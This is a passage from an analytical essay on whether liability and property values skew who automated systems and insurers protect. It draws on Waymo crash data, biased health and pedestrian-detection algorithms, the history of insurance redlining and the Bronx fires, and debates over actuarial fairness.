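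Crash reports also show a larger reduction in injury crashes than in crashes in general. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

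Waymo's (2026) latest figures, announced in September, cover 271.3 million miles. Its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. They had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists and 82 percent fewer that injured motorcyclists.

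In Waymo's case, the evidence counts strongly against the claim that liable firms protect property first, but it doesn't show that the company ignores liability. Injuries cost more than vehicle damage in an ordinary collision, so a company that cared only about limiting its liability would often put preventing injuries first too. Early braking also prevents injuries in some collisions that still damage the vehicle, whatever the car's designers intended.

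On their face, the airbag figures suggest that Waymo's cars protect their own passengers much better than they protect people in other cars. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo were 95 percent rarer than for human drivers. Subtracting these from the crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle gives the number in which only another vehicle's airbag went off, and that number was lower by only a little over half.

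A more innocent explanation is that when one car runs into the back of another, the airbags usually go off in the car behind, if at all. Front-to-rear crashes are also the type of injury crash that Waymo has reduced least, by 48 percent. A robotaxi has limited control over a driver who follows too closely, though it can brake earlier and more gently. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to check how hard the Waymo was braking in each crash and whether it needed to.

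A change in the mix of crashes can be mistaken for a change in risk. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of human drivers', but Waymo has fewer of them per mile than human drivers do. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among crashes that happened, which is useful for finding weak spots but doesn't show how likely anyone is to be hurt.

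Waymo publishes results by city and for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but not by neighborhood income or by the victim's age, race or disability. Researchers could fill part of the gap by matching Waymo's downloadable data to census data on income. The downloads include Waymo's mileage, human mileage and human crashes for small squares of the map, and zip codes for most of Waymo's crashes.

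The number of injury crashes limits what such a study could find. Waymo's cars were in about 180 of them, enough to detect a twofold difference between the richer and poorer halves of its mileage. Only seven of those crashes were in the pedestrian category. If pedestrians faced twice the risk in the poorer half, the most likely result would be about five crashes there and two in the richer half. But a split at least that bad for the poorer half would occur 23 percent of the time even if the risk were the same in both halves.

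Insurers also have too little local crash data to rely on it alone. Jang calculates how much weight an insurer should give a city's own Waymo record when setting prices there, with the rest going to experience elsewhere. The weights range from 0.12 to 0.46, even with 648 crashes in four cities, and the data are thinner still for a single neighborhood or software version. Instead of waiting for more injuries, testers could measure how closely the cars pass pedestrians on different streets and how early they brake.

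Outsiders cannot calculate even a basic crash rate for Waymo's competitors, because American companies must report crashes but not mileage. IIHS found that only Waymo had published the mileage needed to calculate one.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-documented case of software that follows a payer's costs comes from American health care and doesn't involve damages. Many hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. It compared the scores with the patients' later costs and with medical records of how ill they were.

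The algorithm did not use race and predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed help, and cost is a poor substitute for need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. So they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

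Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a program that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap disappeared. The share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers also tested a simpler remedy, training new versions of the algorithm on the same data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that a target combining health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84 percent.

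The true gap may have been larger. Patients who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses as well as lower bills, so a count of diagnosed illnesses probably understates how ill they are. A new algorithm trained on diagnoses would have the same problem, though less severely than one trained on cost.

A federal rule adopted in 2024 forbids health providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through such tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A search for such inputs would have missed the racial bias in the 2019 algorithm, which did not use race. Auditors therefore have to check what an algorithm predicts as well as its inputs.

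Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for Americans aged 65 and over, has tied some vendors' pay to lower spending. Its WISeR trial began in six states in January 2026 and is due to last six years. The trial is designed to target treatments prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for these treatments and receive a share of the spending they avert. A clinician must make any decision to refuse a request, and the quality of the reviews also affects what the companies earn.

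A company can profit from wrongly refusing a treatment while the patient bears the harm. The number of refusals can't show whether this is happening, because some of the refused treatments are wasteful. A better test would follow patients after a refusal and compare their health by race, income and illness. Counting successful appeals would help, but it would miss patients who never appeal.

### Whom the detectors miss

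A car's software has to detect a pedestrian before the car can avoid them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images in which they had labeled people by age and sex. For skin tone, they used existing labels on a smaller set of American images. The table gives the average share of people the detectors missed.

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
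|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that the best detectors of the time did worse on children. Better detectors don't necessarily close the gap. Faster RCNN, one of the most accurate, missed 5 percent of adults but 26 percent of children.

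The revised version of *Bias Behind the Wheel* found an average gap of less than half a percentage point between detection rates for dark-skinned and light-skinned people, which is not statistically significant. Three detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often. The first version had reported that detectors were 7.5 percentage points worse at detecting dark-skinned people, and news outlets repeated that figure. The revised results don't rule out a problem in particular conditions or in other detectors, especially as the images contained only 789 dark-skinned people.

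There is hardly any data for measuring how well driving systems protect wheelchair users. The standard driving datasets label people as pedestrians without recording whether they use a wheelchair, walker or cane, as *PMMA* (2026) points out, so researchers cannot use them to calculate a separate miss rate for wheelchair users. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, collected 467 images of different wheelchairs and found that software classified them well in clear images but much worse in heavily blurred ones. They wanted to help design vehicles that wheelchair users can ride in. There seems to be no public data on whether cars brake in time for wheelchair users at crosswalks.

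Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, examined nearly 195,000 images of pedestrians and found that detectors did worse on people seen from the side, which is how people crossing in front of a car usually appear.

These research detectors worked on single images, and missing a person in one image is much less serious than a car failing to detect them, because a moving car gets many chances to detect the same person. Robotaxis such as Waymo's also carry radar and laser sensors, which don't need daylight, but ordinary cars have less equipment. In tests by the motoring association AAA, the automatic brakes of four recent sedans avoided a pedestrian dummy at night 60 percent of the time, up from 0 percent in 2019, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*. High-visibility clothing helped some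 systems and made others miss the dummy. The dummy represented an adult, so the results don't show how the cars would do with a child.

Liability is an unlikely cause of the gap for children. Academic researchers built most of these detectors and don't pay damages when one misses a child. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often because children take up less of the image and small figures are hard to detect. Liability should, if anything, push companies to detect children better, because severely injured children can need decades of care and courts rarely blame small children for running into the road.

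The way researchers score detectors may help explain why the gap between children and adults has lasted. Children made up 3 percent of the people labeled by age. If a developer lowered the miss rate for children to the rate for adults, the overall miss rate would improve by only 0.6 percentage points, so a team that competes on the overall score has little reason to work on the gap.

Liability could still affect whether a company fixes a detection problem before it sells a car. A fair test would compare how well commercial cars detect children before and after a change in who pays for crashes, such as when a manufacturer starts to accept liability. For wheelchair users, the company would first need data to tell whether its cars detect them poorly.

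### Wildfires and home values

Property values can influence who gets protected even when nobody expects to pay damages. The US government fights many wildfires in the American West, and federal law largely shields it from lawsuits over how it deploys its crews. *Priorities and Effectiveness in Wildfire Management* (Plantinga, Walsh and Wibbenmeyer, 2022) used the final boundaries of more than 1,400 western fires to infer what the crews had tried to save.

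Fires can stop at rivers, bare rock and damp ground without firefighters' help, so the researchers used a fire simulator to account for vegetation, terrain and weather. Fires were still more likely to stop as they approached homes, especially expensive ones. Homes one to two kilometers beyond a fire's edge also affected whether it stopped, which suggests that crews were acting to protect homes the flames had not reached.

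The study can't show that commanders took house prices into account, because other factors could explain its results. Expensive homes may have better roads, more water and stronger local fire departments, and some insurers send private crews to protect their customers' houses. Wealthy residents may also be better at getting officials to respond. *Inequality in Agency Responsiveness* (Anderson, Plantinga and Wibbenmeyer) found that a nearby wildfire led to more federal projects to clear flammable vegetation, mainly around communities that were richer, whiter and better educated.

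The same uncertainty would apply to a fleet of delivery robots that drives more cautiously past expensive houses. The cause might be larger damages, but it might also be complaints from residents, pressure from the city or training data recorded mostly on wide suburban streets. To isolate the effect of liability, a researcher would need to compare the robots' behavior on the same streets before and after a change in what the fleet pays for an injury, such as a new cap on damages. If the robots started passing people more closely after the cap took effect, while robots in a neighboring state without a cap did not, liability would be the most likely reason.

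## Checking for the practices known as insurance redlining

Insurance redlining means refusing, limiting or overpricing cover in an area because of who lives there, or using rules that have the same effect. American insurers did this for decades, and civil rights groups, regulators and courts slowly learned how to detect it. Their methods are useful for examining AI systems because a company whose robots take less care on some streets can give the same explanations insurers once gave, such as crime, old buildings or cost.

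### Life insurance and mortgage maps

In 1881 Prudential, which sold small life insurance policies to working families, cut the benefit on Black customers' policies by a third and kept charging them the same premium. Massachusetts banned unequal terms in 1884, and other northern states followed. Prudential responded by telling its agents to stop seeking Black customers. Anyone who checked only whether its terms were equal would have missed this.

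Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at Prudential, defended the policy in 1896 by pointing to higher death rates among Black Americans, which he attributed to race. W. E. B. Du Bois replied that white people in some European cities died at similar rates, which suggested that living conditions were the cause. But race-based pricing lasted well into the 20th century. In 2000 the insurer American General agreed to pay about $206 million to settle claims over small burial policies that had cost Black customers more.

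The word "redlining" is better known from mortgage lending. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency that refinanced mortgages, graded neighborhoods in more than 200 cities and colored the lowest grade red. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages, warned in its 1938 manual against "inharmonious racial groups".

Economists disagree about how much harm the maps themselves caused. *How FAIR Plans Confronted Redlining in America* (2023), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites research that compared children who grew up on either side of the maps' boundaries and attributed to the maps 0.2 fewer years of schooling and $1,500 to $6,000 less annual income in adulthood. But Price Fishback and colleagues found that the FHA was already avoiding the neighborhoods where most Black city residents lived before the Home Owners' Loan Corporation drew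 its maps, and that the FHA's lending pattern barely changed afterward. The Corporation itself lent widely in those neighborhoods.

Both findings could be right if other lenders used the maps, or if the boundaries followed differences that already existed. Similarly, a color-coded risk map in a robot company's files would show an examiner what someone believed about the neighborhoods, but not whether the map changed the robots' routes or speeds.

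### Red lines on underwriters' maps

Property insurers also redlined neighborhoods. After riots in Detroit, Newark and other cities in the summer of 1967, many insurers threatened to stop covering city neighborhoods. In January 1968, the President's National Advisory Panel on Insurance in Riot-Affected Areas reported in *Meeting the Insurance Crisis of Our Cities* that the problem was older than the riots. The panel had little reason to exaggerate, since three of its seven members ran insurance companies.

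The panel's staff interviewed about 1,500 homeowners and 1,500 business owners in poor areas of six cities. Nearly 30 percent of the homeowners and more than 40 percent of the business owners had serious problems with property insurance. Only 6 percent of the homeowners had no fire insurance, and just over half of those said they couldn't get it. A count of uninsured homes would have missed most of these problems, which included high prices, fear of cancellation, and people not reporting losses in case the insurer dropped them.

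In a guide, one insurer told its underwriters, the employees who decide which applications to accept, to draw a red line around "questionable areas" on their office maps. A New York agent testified that companies there called such places "K.O. areas", short for "knock-out". Insurers found it cheaper to rule out a neighborhood than to inspect each building in it.

Much of the exclusion happened before anyone applied. An agent who sent in too many risky applications could lose the right to sell the company's policies, and an agent in Kansas City admitted to discouraging business from "trouble spots". An insurer that excluded people this way could therefore truthfully report that it had refused very few applicants.

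Riots were a weak explanation for these insurance problems. Insured losses from the 1967 riots were less than $75 million, about a tenth of the cost of Hurricane Betsy two years earlier, and St. Louis had severe insurance problems without any riots. The panel accepted that insurers had some grounds for caution, such as old wiring and closely packed buildings, but objected that these dangers might not apply to a particular house.

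### The FAIR plans

Later in 1968 Congress adopted the panel's main proposal, Fair Access to Insurance Requirements (FAIR) plans. Owners whom private insurers had turned down could ask for an inspection. The plan then listed any necessary repairs and insured the property if it met reasonable standards. It could not reject a property because of its neighborhood. Private insurers shared the plan's losses and could buy federal protection against future riots. By 1970, 26 states had a plan.

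An earlier program in Boston had shown that many excluded buildings were insurable. Insurers had treated all of Roxbury, a poor neighborhood, as substandard. Between 1960 and August 1967, the program received about 25,000 requests for inspection, and insurers declined only 2,040 applications. Fire losses in Roxbury fell, although the Chicago Fed attributes part of the decline to the city, which replaced condemned buildings and helped owners pay for repairs.

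Nationally, only 4.8 percent of FAIR policies had a loss in a typical year between 1968 and 1974, according to testimony in *Public Affairs; U.S. Senate Insurance Hearings*, a recording in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. But by September 1977 only five of 27 plans had ever made an underwriting profit, meaning that their premiums had covered their claims and expenses. Plans can lose money even when claims are rare, because a few large fires can use up the premiums of hundreds of owners who never make a claim. The losses therefore show that the plans' buildings were expensive to insure as a group, but not that a particular owner in Roxbury was a bad risk.

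In 11 of the 28 states taking part in the late 1970s, the plans also charged more than ordinary insurers, sometimes several times as much, and they usually covered less.

### Buildings worth more burned than standing

FAIR plans often insured a building for its replacement cost minus depreciation. In a declining neighborhood, that could be far more than anyone would pay for the building. The historian Bench Ansfield calls this difference the "insurance gap" in *Born in Flames* (2025), an account of the fires that followed.

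*The Burning of the Bronx*, a book review in Metropolitics, describes how a landlord named Carmine Lanni bought a building on Belmont Avenue in the Bronx for $5,000 and insured it for about 50 times as much. In the summer of 1976, he hired a handyman to set it on fire with 17 families inside. The handyman botched the job, and the building survived. Even with only a one-in-ten chance of collecting, Lanni's expected payout would have been about five times the purchase price.

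The policy paid Lanni for the building but paid the families nothing. He had little reason to fear liability for their deaths or injuries unless someone could prove that he ordered the fire. New York was poorly prepared to prove it, with only 35 fire marshals after the 1975 budget cuts. Lanni's incentive was worse than that of a payer who would owe little for a harm, because he stood to profit from it.

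Sources disagree about how much of the destruction landlords caused. Between 1970 and 1981 the Bronx lost around 100,000 homes, a fifth of its housing, to abandonment and arson combined. *The Uncertain History of the Bronx Fires* (Zipp, 2025) describes all of these homes as burned, which probably overstates the losses from fire. Estimates of how many people lost their homes also conflict. The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* gives 500,000 across the country, while Penguin Random House, the publisher of journalist Joe Flood's rival history *The Fires*, gives more than 600,000 for New York alone.

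Flood blames the city for closing fire companies in poor neighborhoods based on computer models from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Defenders of the RAND project reject this, pointing out that the fire department had hired heavily as alarms doubled in the late 1960s. Having fewer firefighters could explain why fires spread, but not why so many people started them.

Some of the evidence that insurance mattered comes from New York's public housing, where nearly 170,000 families lived in 1977. A Bronx prosecutor found that the city had reported no significant structural fires there, and nobody could profit from burning it. But public housing was also newer and mostly built of concrete and brick, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of insurance.

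In *The Bronx Is Burning*, Ellen, Hartley and colleagues (2025) ran a better test. They had no nationwide records of individual FAIR policies, so they used old city directories to identify neighborhoods that insurance offices had left between 1940 and 1967. They then compared those neighborhoods with others in the same cities, before and after 1968, in states that adopted FAIR plans early and states that did not.

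In the early-adopting states, the neighborhoods that insurers had left lost an extra 313 older homes per census tract by 1990, about 30 percent of the average tract's 1950 stock. The losses were mostly in rental and multi-family buildings, and the effect on owner-occupied homes was small and not statistically significant. The same analysis using law offices instead of insurance offices showed no effect, which makes businesses leaving in general a less likely explanation.

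Building fires also rose by an estimated 32 percent in cities with early plans, though the standard error implies a range from about 4 to 68 percent. The estimate includes accidents and fires caused by neglect as well as arson. It doesn't conflict with GAO's *Arson-for-Profit* (1978), which found no conclusive proof that the plans had encouraged arson. The report did identify weaknesses that landlords exploited, including insurance above market value, poor investigations and cover for almost anyone who asked. Three of the nine plans GAO visited never refused the full amount an owner requested.

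The evidence suggests that badly designed insurance made the destruction worse, but not that it caused most of it. FAIR plans gave owners access to insurance, and in many places tenants suffered as a result. Insurance for an AI system could cause similar harm. If an insurer promised to replace every wrecked delivery robot with a new one, a company with an aging fleet would have less reason to avoid collisions, including collisions with people. An examiner should therefore ask whether anyone would gain from a crash.

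### Rules on value and age

By the 1980s few insurers still drew red lines on maps, but many refused full cover to homes below a certain value or above a certain age. A company might exclude every house worth less than $50,000, or every house built before 1950. These rules didn't mention race or location, and they are the clearest case of insurers using property value to decide whom to protect.

Suppose a city has 10,000 white homeowners and 10,000 Black homeowners, and an insurer refuses to cover homes worth less than $50,000. The rule excludes 10 percent of the white owners' homes and 40 percent of the Black owners' homes. Of the 5,000 excluded households, 4,000 are Black. The rule also builds on earlier discrimination, because homes lose value where banks refuse to lend. A family could be denied insurance for a house whose low value is partly the result of insurers and lenders avoiding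 the street.

Insurers had a serious argument for the rule. An old house might sell for $40,000 and cost $120,000 to rebuild, so a policy that pays to rebuild it creates the same temptation to commit arson that landlords in the Bronx had. But Ellen and colleagues found little sign that people who lived in their own homes, the customers for homeowners' policies, responded to that temptation. An insurer worried about arson could also have limited the payout to the market value, or paid for repairs with modern materials, instead of refusing the customer.

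An examiner can test whether an insurer's minimum home value reflects risk. If the minimum is $50,000, homes worth between $50,000 and $60,000 should produce noticeably larger losses, relative to premiums, than homes worth $100,000. If they don't, the insurer has little basis for assuming that homes worth $45,000 would.

Some rules were purely subjective. In the Senate hearings, a speaker described a company manual that treated someone seen sitting shirtless on the front porch as a bad risk.

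### How investigators proved discrimination

The first checks for redlining were statistical. *Insurance Redlining*, published in 1979 by the Midwestern Advisory Committees to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, examined where insurers in Chicago sold homeowners' policies. It found less insurance in zip codes with more minority residents, even after allowing for fire and theft, which accounted for almost three quarters of what homeowners' insurers paid out there.

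The usual objection is that a count of fires and thefts doesn't measure everything an insurer pays for. *Risk-Based Homeowners Insurance Under Siege* (Detlefsen, 2010) argues that risk explains the shortage of insurance in inner cities, since they have more crime, arson and abandoned buildings, and older homes with poor heating and wiring. Robert Klein, an economist who studied 33 metropolitan areas for the state insurance commissioners in the 1990s, found that insurers faced higher losses in minority neighborhoods. But the racial makeup of a zip code was still related to the price and availability of insurance after he accounted for losses.

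Researchers often use the loss ratio to separate risk from discrimination:

loss ratio = claims paid ÷ premiums collected

Suppose an insurer collects $10 million in premiums in each of two neighborhoods and pays out $6 million in claims in one and $4 million in the other. The loss ratios are 60 and 40 percent. Customers in the second neighborhood get less back for each dollar they pay, which suggests that the insurer overcharges them. If the ratios were equal, higher premiums in one neighborhood would probably reflect higher losses.

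The measure leaves out everyone the insurer refused, so the ratios can be equal even when half of one neighborhood has no insurance. It also counts only the claims an insurer pays. If homeowners are afraid to report losses, or the insurer rejects valid claims, the neighborhood will look safer than it is. The insurer could then defend its prices as fair relative to claims paid while failing people whose losses were not counted.

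Paired testing avoids some of these problems because it measures how a company treats people when they ask for insurance. Two testers contact the same insurer about similar houses, one in a white neighborhood and one in a Black or Latino neighborhood. Investigators then compare whether each tester gets a quote, and the price and conditions offered. In tests by the National Fair Housing Alliance in nine cities in the 1990s, insurers treated the Black or Latino tester worse about half the time. A government-funded study in New York and Phoenix later in the decade found little difference in who received a quote. Neither gives a reliable national rate, because the Alliance, a campaigning group, chose companies it suspected, and the government study covered only the early stages of a purchase.

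Internal evidence is often the most persuasive. The case against American Family, a Wisconsin insurer, included a recording of a sales manager telling a Milwaukee agent that the agent sold too many policies to Black customers. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 law against housing discrimination, applied to home insurers, reasoning, "No insurance, no loan; no loan, no house." In 1995 American Family settled with the Justice Department and the other plaintiffs, agreeing to spend $14.5 million on compensation and housing programs in Milwaukee and to stop refusing to insure homes solely because of their age or price.

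The Nationwide case relied heavily on testers. Housing Opportunities Made Equal, a fair housing group in Richmond, Virginia, sent Black and white testers to ask the company about insuring similar homes. In 1998 a jury awarded the group $100.5 million, all but $500,000 of it in punitive damages. The Virginia Supreme Court threw out the verdict in January 2000 because it decided that the group had no right to sue. The court then agreed to reconsider, but Nationwide, which denied discriminating, settled for $17.5 million before the court ruled again.

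### From manuals to algorithms

The most detailed recent studies of insurance prices are about car insurance. In 2017, ProPublica and *Consumer Reports* compared premiums for the same driver in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. Some large insurers charged as much as 30 percent more in mostly minority zip codes than in other zip codes with similar accident costs. The industry objected that the study used average losses for all insurers, while each company sets prices from its own data. An earlier study of Missouri by the economists Scott Harrington and Greg Niehaus found that loss ratios were no lower in zip codes with more minority residents, which suggests that premiums there were in line with claims. The findings may differ because of the states, the years or the methods studied, and only the insurers have the data to determine why.

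Newer disputes concern how insurers handle claims. In the lawsuit *Huskey v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company* (2022), Black homeowners in Illinois allege that State Farm asked Black customers for more paperwork, made them deal with its staff more often and took longer to pay them. The homeowners rely on a survey of State Farm customers in several Midwestern states, and they blame software that predicts which claims may be fraudulent.

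They don't need to show that the software has a field for race. Mark Dredze, a computer scientist quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag* (2025), explains that an algorithm can infer race from where people live, what they buy and their names. Courthouse News reported that the complaint also describes a home's age and value as substitutes for race in underwriting.

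In September 2023 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed, according to Simpson Thacher's *Illinois Court Dismisses Some But Not All Causes of Action Against Insurer* (2023). The parties have since begun exchanging evidence about State Farm's automated tools. *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination* (Romero, 2025) describes a similar lawsuit that an elderly couple in Alabama filed in October 2025. No court has yet found that State Farm's software discriminates. The company's internal data will matter more than a customer survey, which can show that some customers waited longer but not why.

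The Illinois case depends on disparate impact, the rule that a policy can be illegal because it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended the harm. Under a regulation that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted in 2013, the plaintiff first shows that a practice causes the unequal harm. The company can then answer that it needs the practice to achieve a legitimate aim. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would achieve the same aim.

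In January 2026, HUD proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulations and leaving the standard to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). The repeal was still a proposal in late April (Lehman, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, 2026). It would make the outcome of disparate-impact lawsuits harder to predict but would not end them, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them. The Justice Department has gone further, removing disparate impact in December 2025 from its own rules under Title VI, the civil rights law for programs that receive federal money (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

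Colorado has moved in the opposite direction with a 2021 law that prohibits insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. The state's regulation originally covered life insurers. An amendment extended it in October 2025 to car and health insurers, which had to comply fully by July 1, 2026. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) explains that insurers must document principles and oversight designed to prevent unfair discrimination. The regulation also covers telematics, the data insurers collect about how customers drive, according to Actuarial Review.

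The regulation does not cover homeowners' insurance, where property redlining began. It also applies to insurers, not to the companies that operate cars or robots. If a Colorado insurer used biased data to set a driver's premium, the state could ask for its records, but the regulation would not apply to a delivery company that used the same data to decide how fast its robots should pass that driver's house.

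### A checklist for an AI system

The history suggests four practices to look for. Each can have an innocent explanation, so the table includes one to rule out.

| Practice | What to check | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Areas excluded from service | Service maps over time, compared with race and income, and the reasons staff recorded for each boundary | Steep roads, poor sidewalks, distance from the depot |
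| Minimum-value rules | Any input for home price, order size, car value or credit score, and what happens just above and below each cutoff | A cutoff that closely follows measured risk |
| Slower response | Actual time from an alarm or a report to human help, by neighborhood | Traffic, distance, time of day |
| Heavier scrutiny of claims | Documents requested, days to payment and share of claims paid, for similar injuries | Real differences in fraud or evidence |

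Amazon's same-day delivery shows why the first check needs a map. In 2016 Bloomberg found that the service covered most of Boston but left out three zip codes in and around Roxbury, the neighborhood that insurers had once treated as uninsurable. Amazon said it chose areas by their distance from its warehouses and the number of members living there, and didn't consider race. It added Roxbury soon after the report. A rule based on existing customers can exclude a neighborhood that earlier companies avoided, even if the people who wrote it have never heard of redlining.

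For the third check, an examiner should measure actual response times instead of accepting a company's predictions. Flood argues that RAND's models went wrong partly because they treated fire companies as available when many were already fighting other fires. A robotaxi company could make the same mistake if it assumed its remote staff were always free to help a stopped car.

The fourth check matters for safety as well as for fairness to claimants. If a company's software rejects half of the valid claims from one neighborhood, the company's expected liability there falls by half, which weakens its financial incentive to prevent injuries. To detect this, an examiner can compare payouts per injury across neighborhoods for injuries of similar severity, using hospital or police records to include people who never filed a claim. A low figure means that injuries in that neighborhood cost the company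 less.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Redlining denied insurance to customers or would-be customers, while the worry about liability mainly concerns third parties. A homeowner whom an insurer turned down knew about the refusal and could complain, and a civil rights group could send someone else to ask for the same policy. A pedestrian doesn't ask a passing robot for more room and may never learn that robots give more room to people on another street. Testers would have to measure how the robots behave on each street.

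When an insurer left a neighborhood, residents lost protection but still faced the danger of fire. A departing robot fleet removes the danger it posed, so residents lose deliveries but may be safer, unless human drivers who crash more often replace the robots. A lack of service is therefore evidence of unequal access, but by itself it is weak evidence of unequal safety.

The insurers' main defense was that homeowners in some areas brought more risk and should pay for it. That defense doesn't transfer easily to an AI system's choices about whose safety to prioritize, because a pedestrian whose injury would lead to a small award isn't any more likely to be hit, and pays no premium that a company could adjust.

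## Judging whether unequal treatment is actuarially fair

Insurers defend themselves against charges of redlining by appealing to actuarial fairness, the principle that each policyholder's premium should match their expected loss. A homeowner with a 2 percent yearly chance of a $10,000 fire would pay $200 plus a share of the insurer's expenses, and a neighbor with a 1 percent chance would pay $100 plus the same share. A company whose robots take less care on some streets could make the same argument by pointing out that accidents there cost less and that its insurer's prices reflect this.

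"Actuarially fair" can describe a calculation or make a moral claim. The philosopher Norman Daniels separated the two in *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic* (1990). At the time, 86 percent of commercial health insurers in an American survey screened applicants for HIV. Two defenders of the screening had argued that insurers had a responsibility to match premiums to risk, because healthy customers would otherwise pay for sick ones. Daniels replied that a premium can be accurate without being just. The defenders also had to assume that people are entitled to profit from any trait they happen to have, including good health, and few people accept that for race or sex.

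### The case for charging by risk

If both homeowners paid $150, the safer one would contribute $50 a year toward the neighbor's risk. Defenders of actuarial fairness object to that subsidy and doubt that it can last. Abraham (1985), in *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification*, pointed out that people can usually go without insurance if it costs too much. If the safer homeowner drops out, the insurer has to collect $200 from the one who stays, a problem economists call adverse selection.

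Adverse selection may be less common than insurers suggest. Swedloff (2020), in *The New Regulatory Imperative for Insurance*, cites research suggesting that in some markets cautious people are more likely to buy insurance, even though they pose less risk. The law also requires most drivers to have insurance, so they can switch insurers but can't legally drive without cover.

Abraham also argued that price classes should ideally encourage customers to prevent losses. A discount for fire sprinklers does this, but a car insurance surcharge for being 19 does it only by persuading some 19-year-olds not to drive. His argument therefore supports basing prices on things people can change, but gives little support for basing them on age, sex or genes.

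None of these arguments shows that charging by risk is fair to the person who pays more. Pantin (2025) tries to show this in *Premium Justice* with two invented customers, Charles and David. Charles has a genetic disease and expects higher medical bills than David. Both dislike uncertainty enough to pay 25 percent more than their expected bills for full cover.

| | Charles | David |
|---|---|---|
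| Expected medical bills | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| Most he would pay for insurance | $6,250 | $4,375 |
| Gain if both pay $4,250 | $2,000 | $125 |
| Gain if each pays his expected bills | $1,250 | $875 |

Insurance makes the two men better off by $2,125 in total, but only because they pool their risks. Pantin argues that neither has a better claim to that gain, so they should share it as equally as possible. Charging each man according to his risk splits the gain more equally than charging both the same premium.

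The argument doesn't lead to the actuarially fair price. An exactly equal split would give each man $1,062.50, so Charles would pay $5,187.50, more than his expected bills, and David would pay less than his. The argument also assumes that an extra dollar is worth as much to Charles as to David, and it sets aside the bad luck of Charles's disease. Pantin thinks governments should generally deal with such bad luck through taxes and benefits, but concedes that the case for charging by risk is weaker where regulating insurance is the only politically workable way to meet basic needs.

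The philosopher Xavier Landes (2015), in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, is more critical of the principle but also treats insurance as a form of cooperation whose gains and burdens people have to divide. If that is right, a premium's accuracy doesn't determine whether it is fair. Charging accurate premiums is one way to divide the burdens, and it needs a justification like any other.

### Unchosen risks and chosen categories

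Charles didn't choose his genes, and many people think nobody should pay more for bad luck. Pantin responds by comparing a poor neighborhood of modest homes beside a fire-prone forest with a rich neighborhood of inherited mansions far from it. If regulators banned every price difference based on unchosen circumstances, the poor families would no longer pay extra for the forest, but they would also lose the discount for having cheaper homes, so the ban could help or hurt them. This is a good objection to a blanket ban, but not to one that forbids charging extra for the forest and still allows the discount.

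A targeted ban requires someone to decide what counts as a choice, which can be hard, as Barry and Charpentier (2022) show in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*. Some people live in flood zones because they like the view, and others because they can't afford to live elsewhere. Even smoking was once disputed. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that the same genes might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. If he had been right, charging smokers more would have partly meant charging them for their genes.

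Insurers also choose the categories. In American lawsuits over car insurance in the 1980s, plaintiffs argued that women had cheaper claims because they drove fewer miles. An insurer that records sex but not mileage will undercharge a woman who drives a lot and overcharge a man who drives little, even if its average for each sex is correct. People in each class differ in ways the insurer hasn't measured, so "matching the individual's risk" always means matching the average of a group the insurer has defined.

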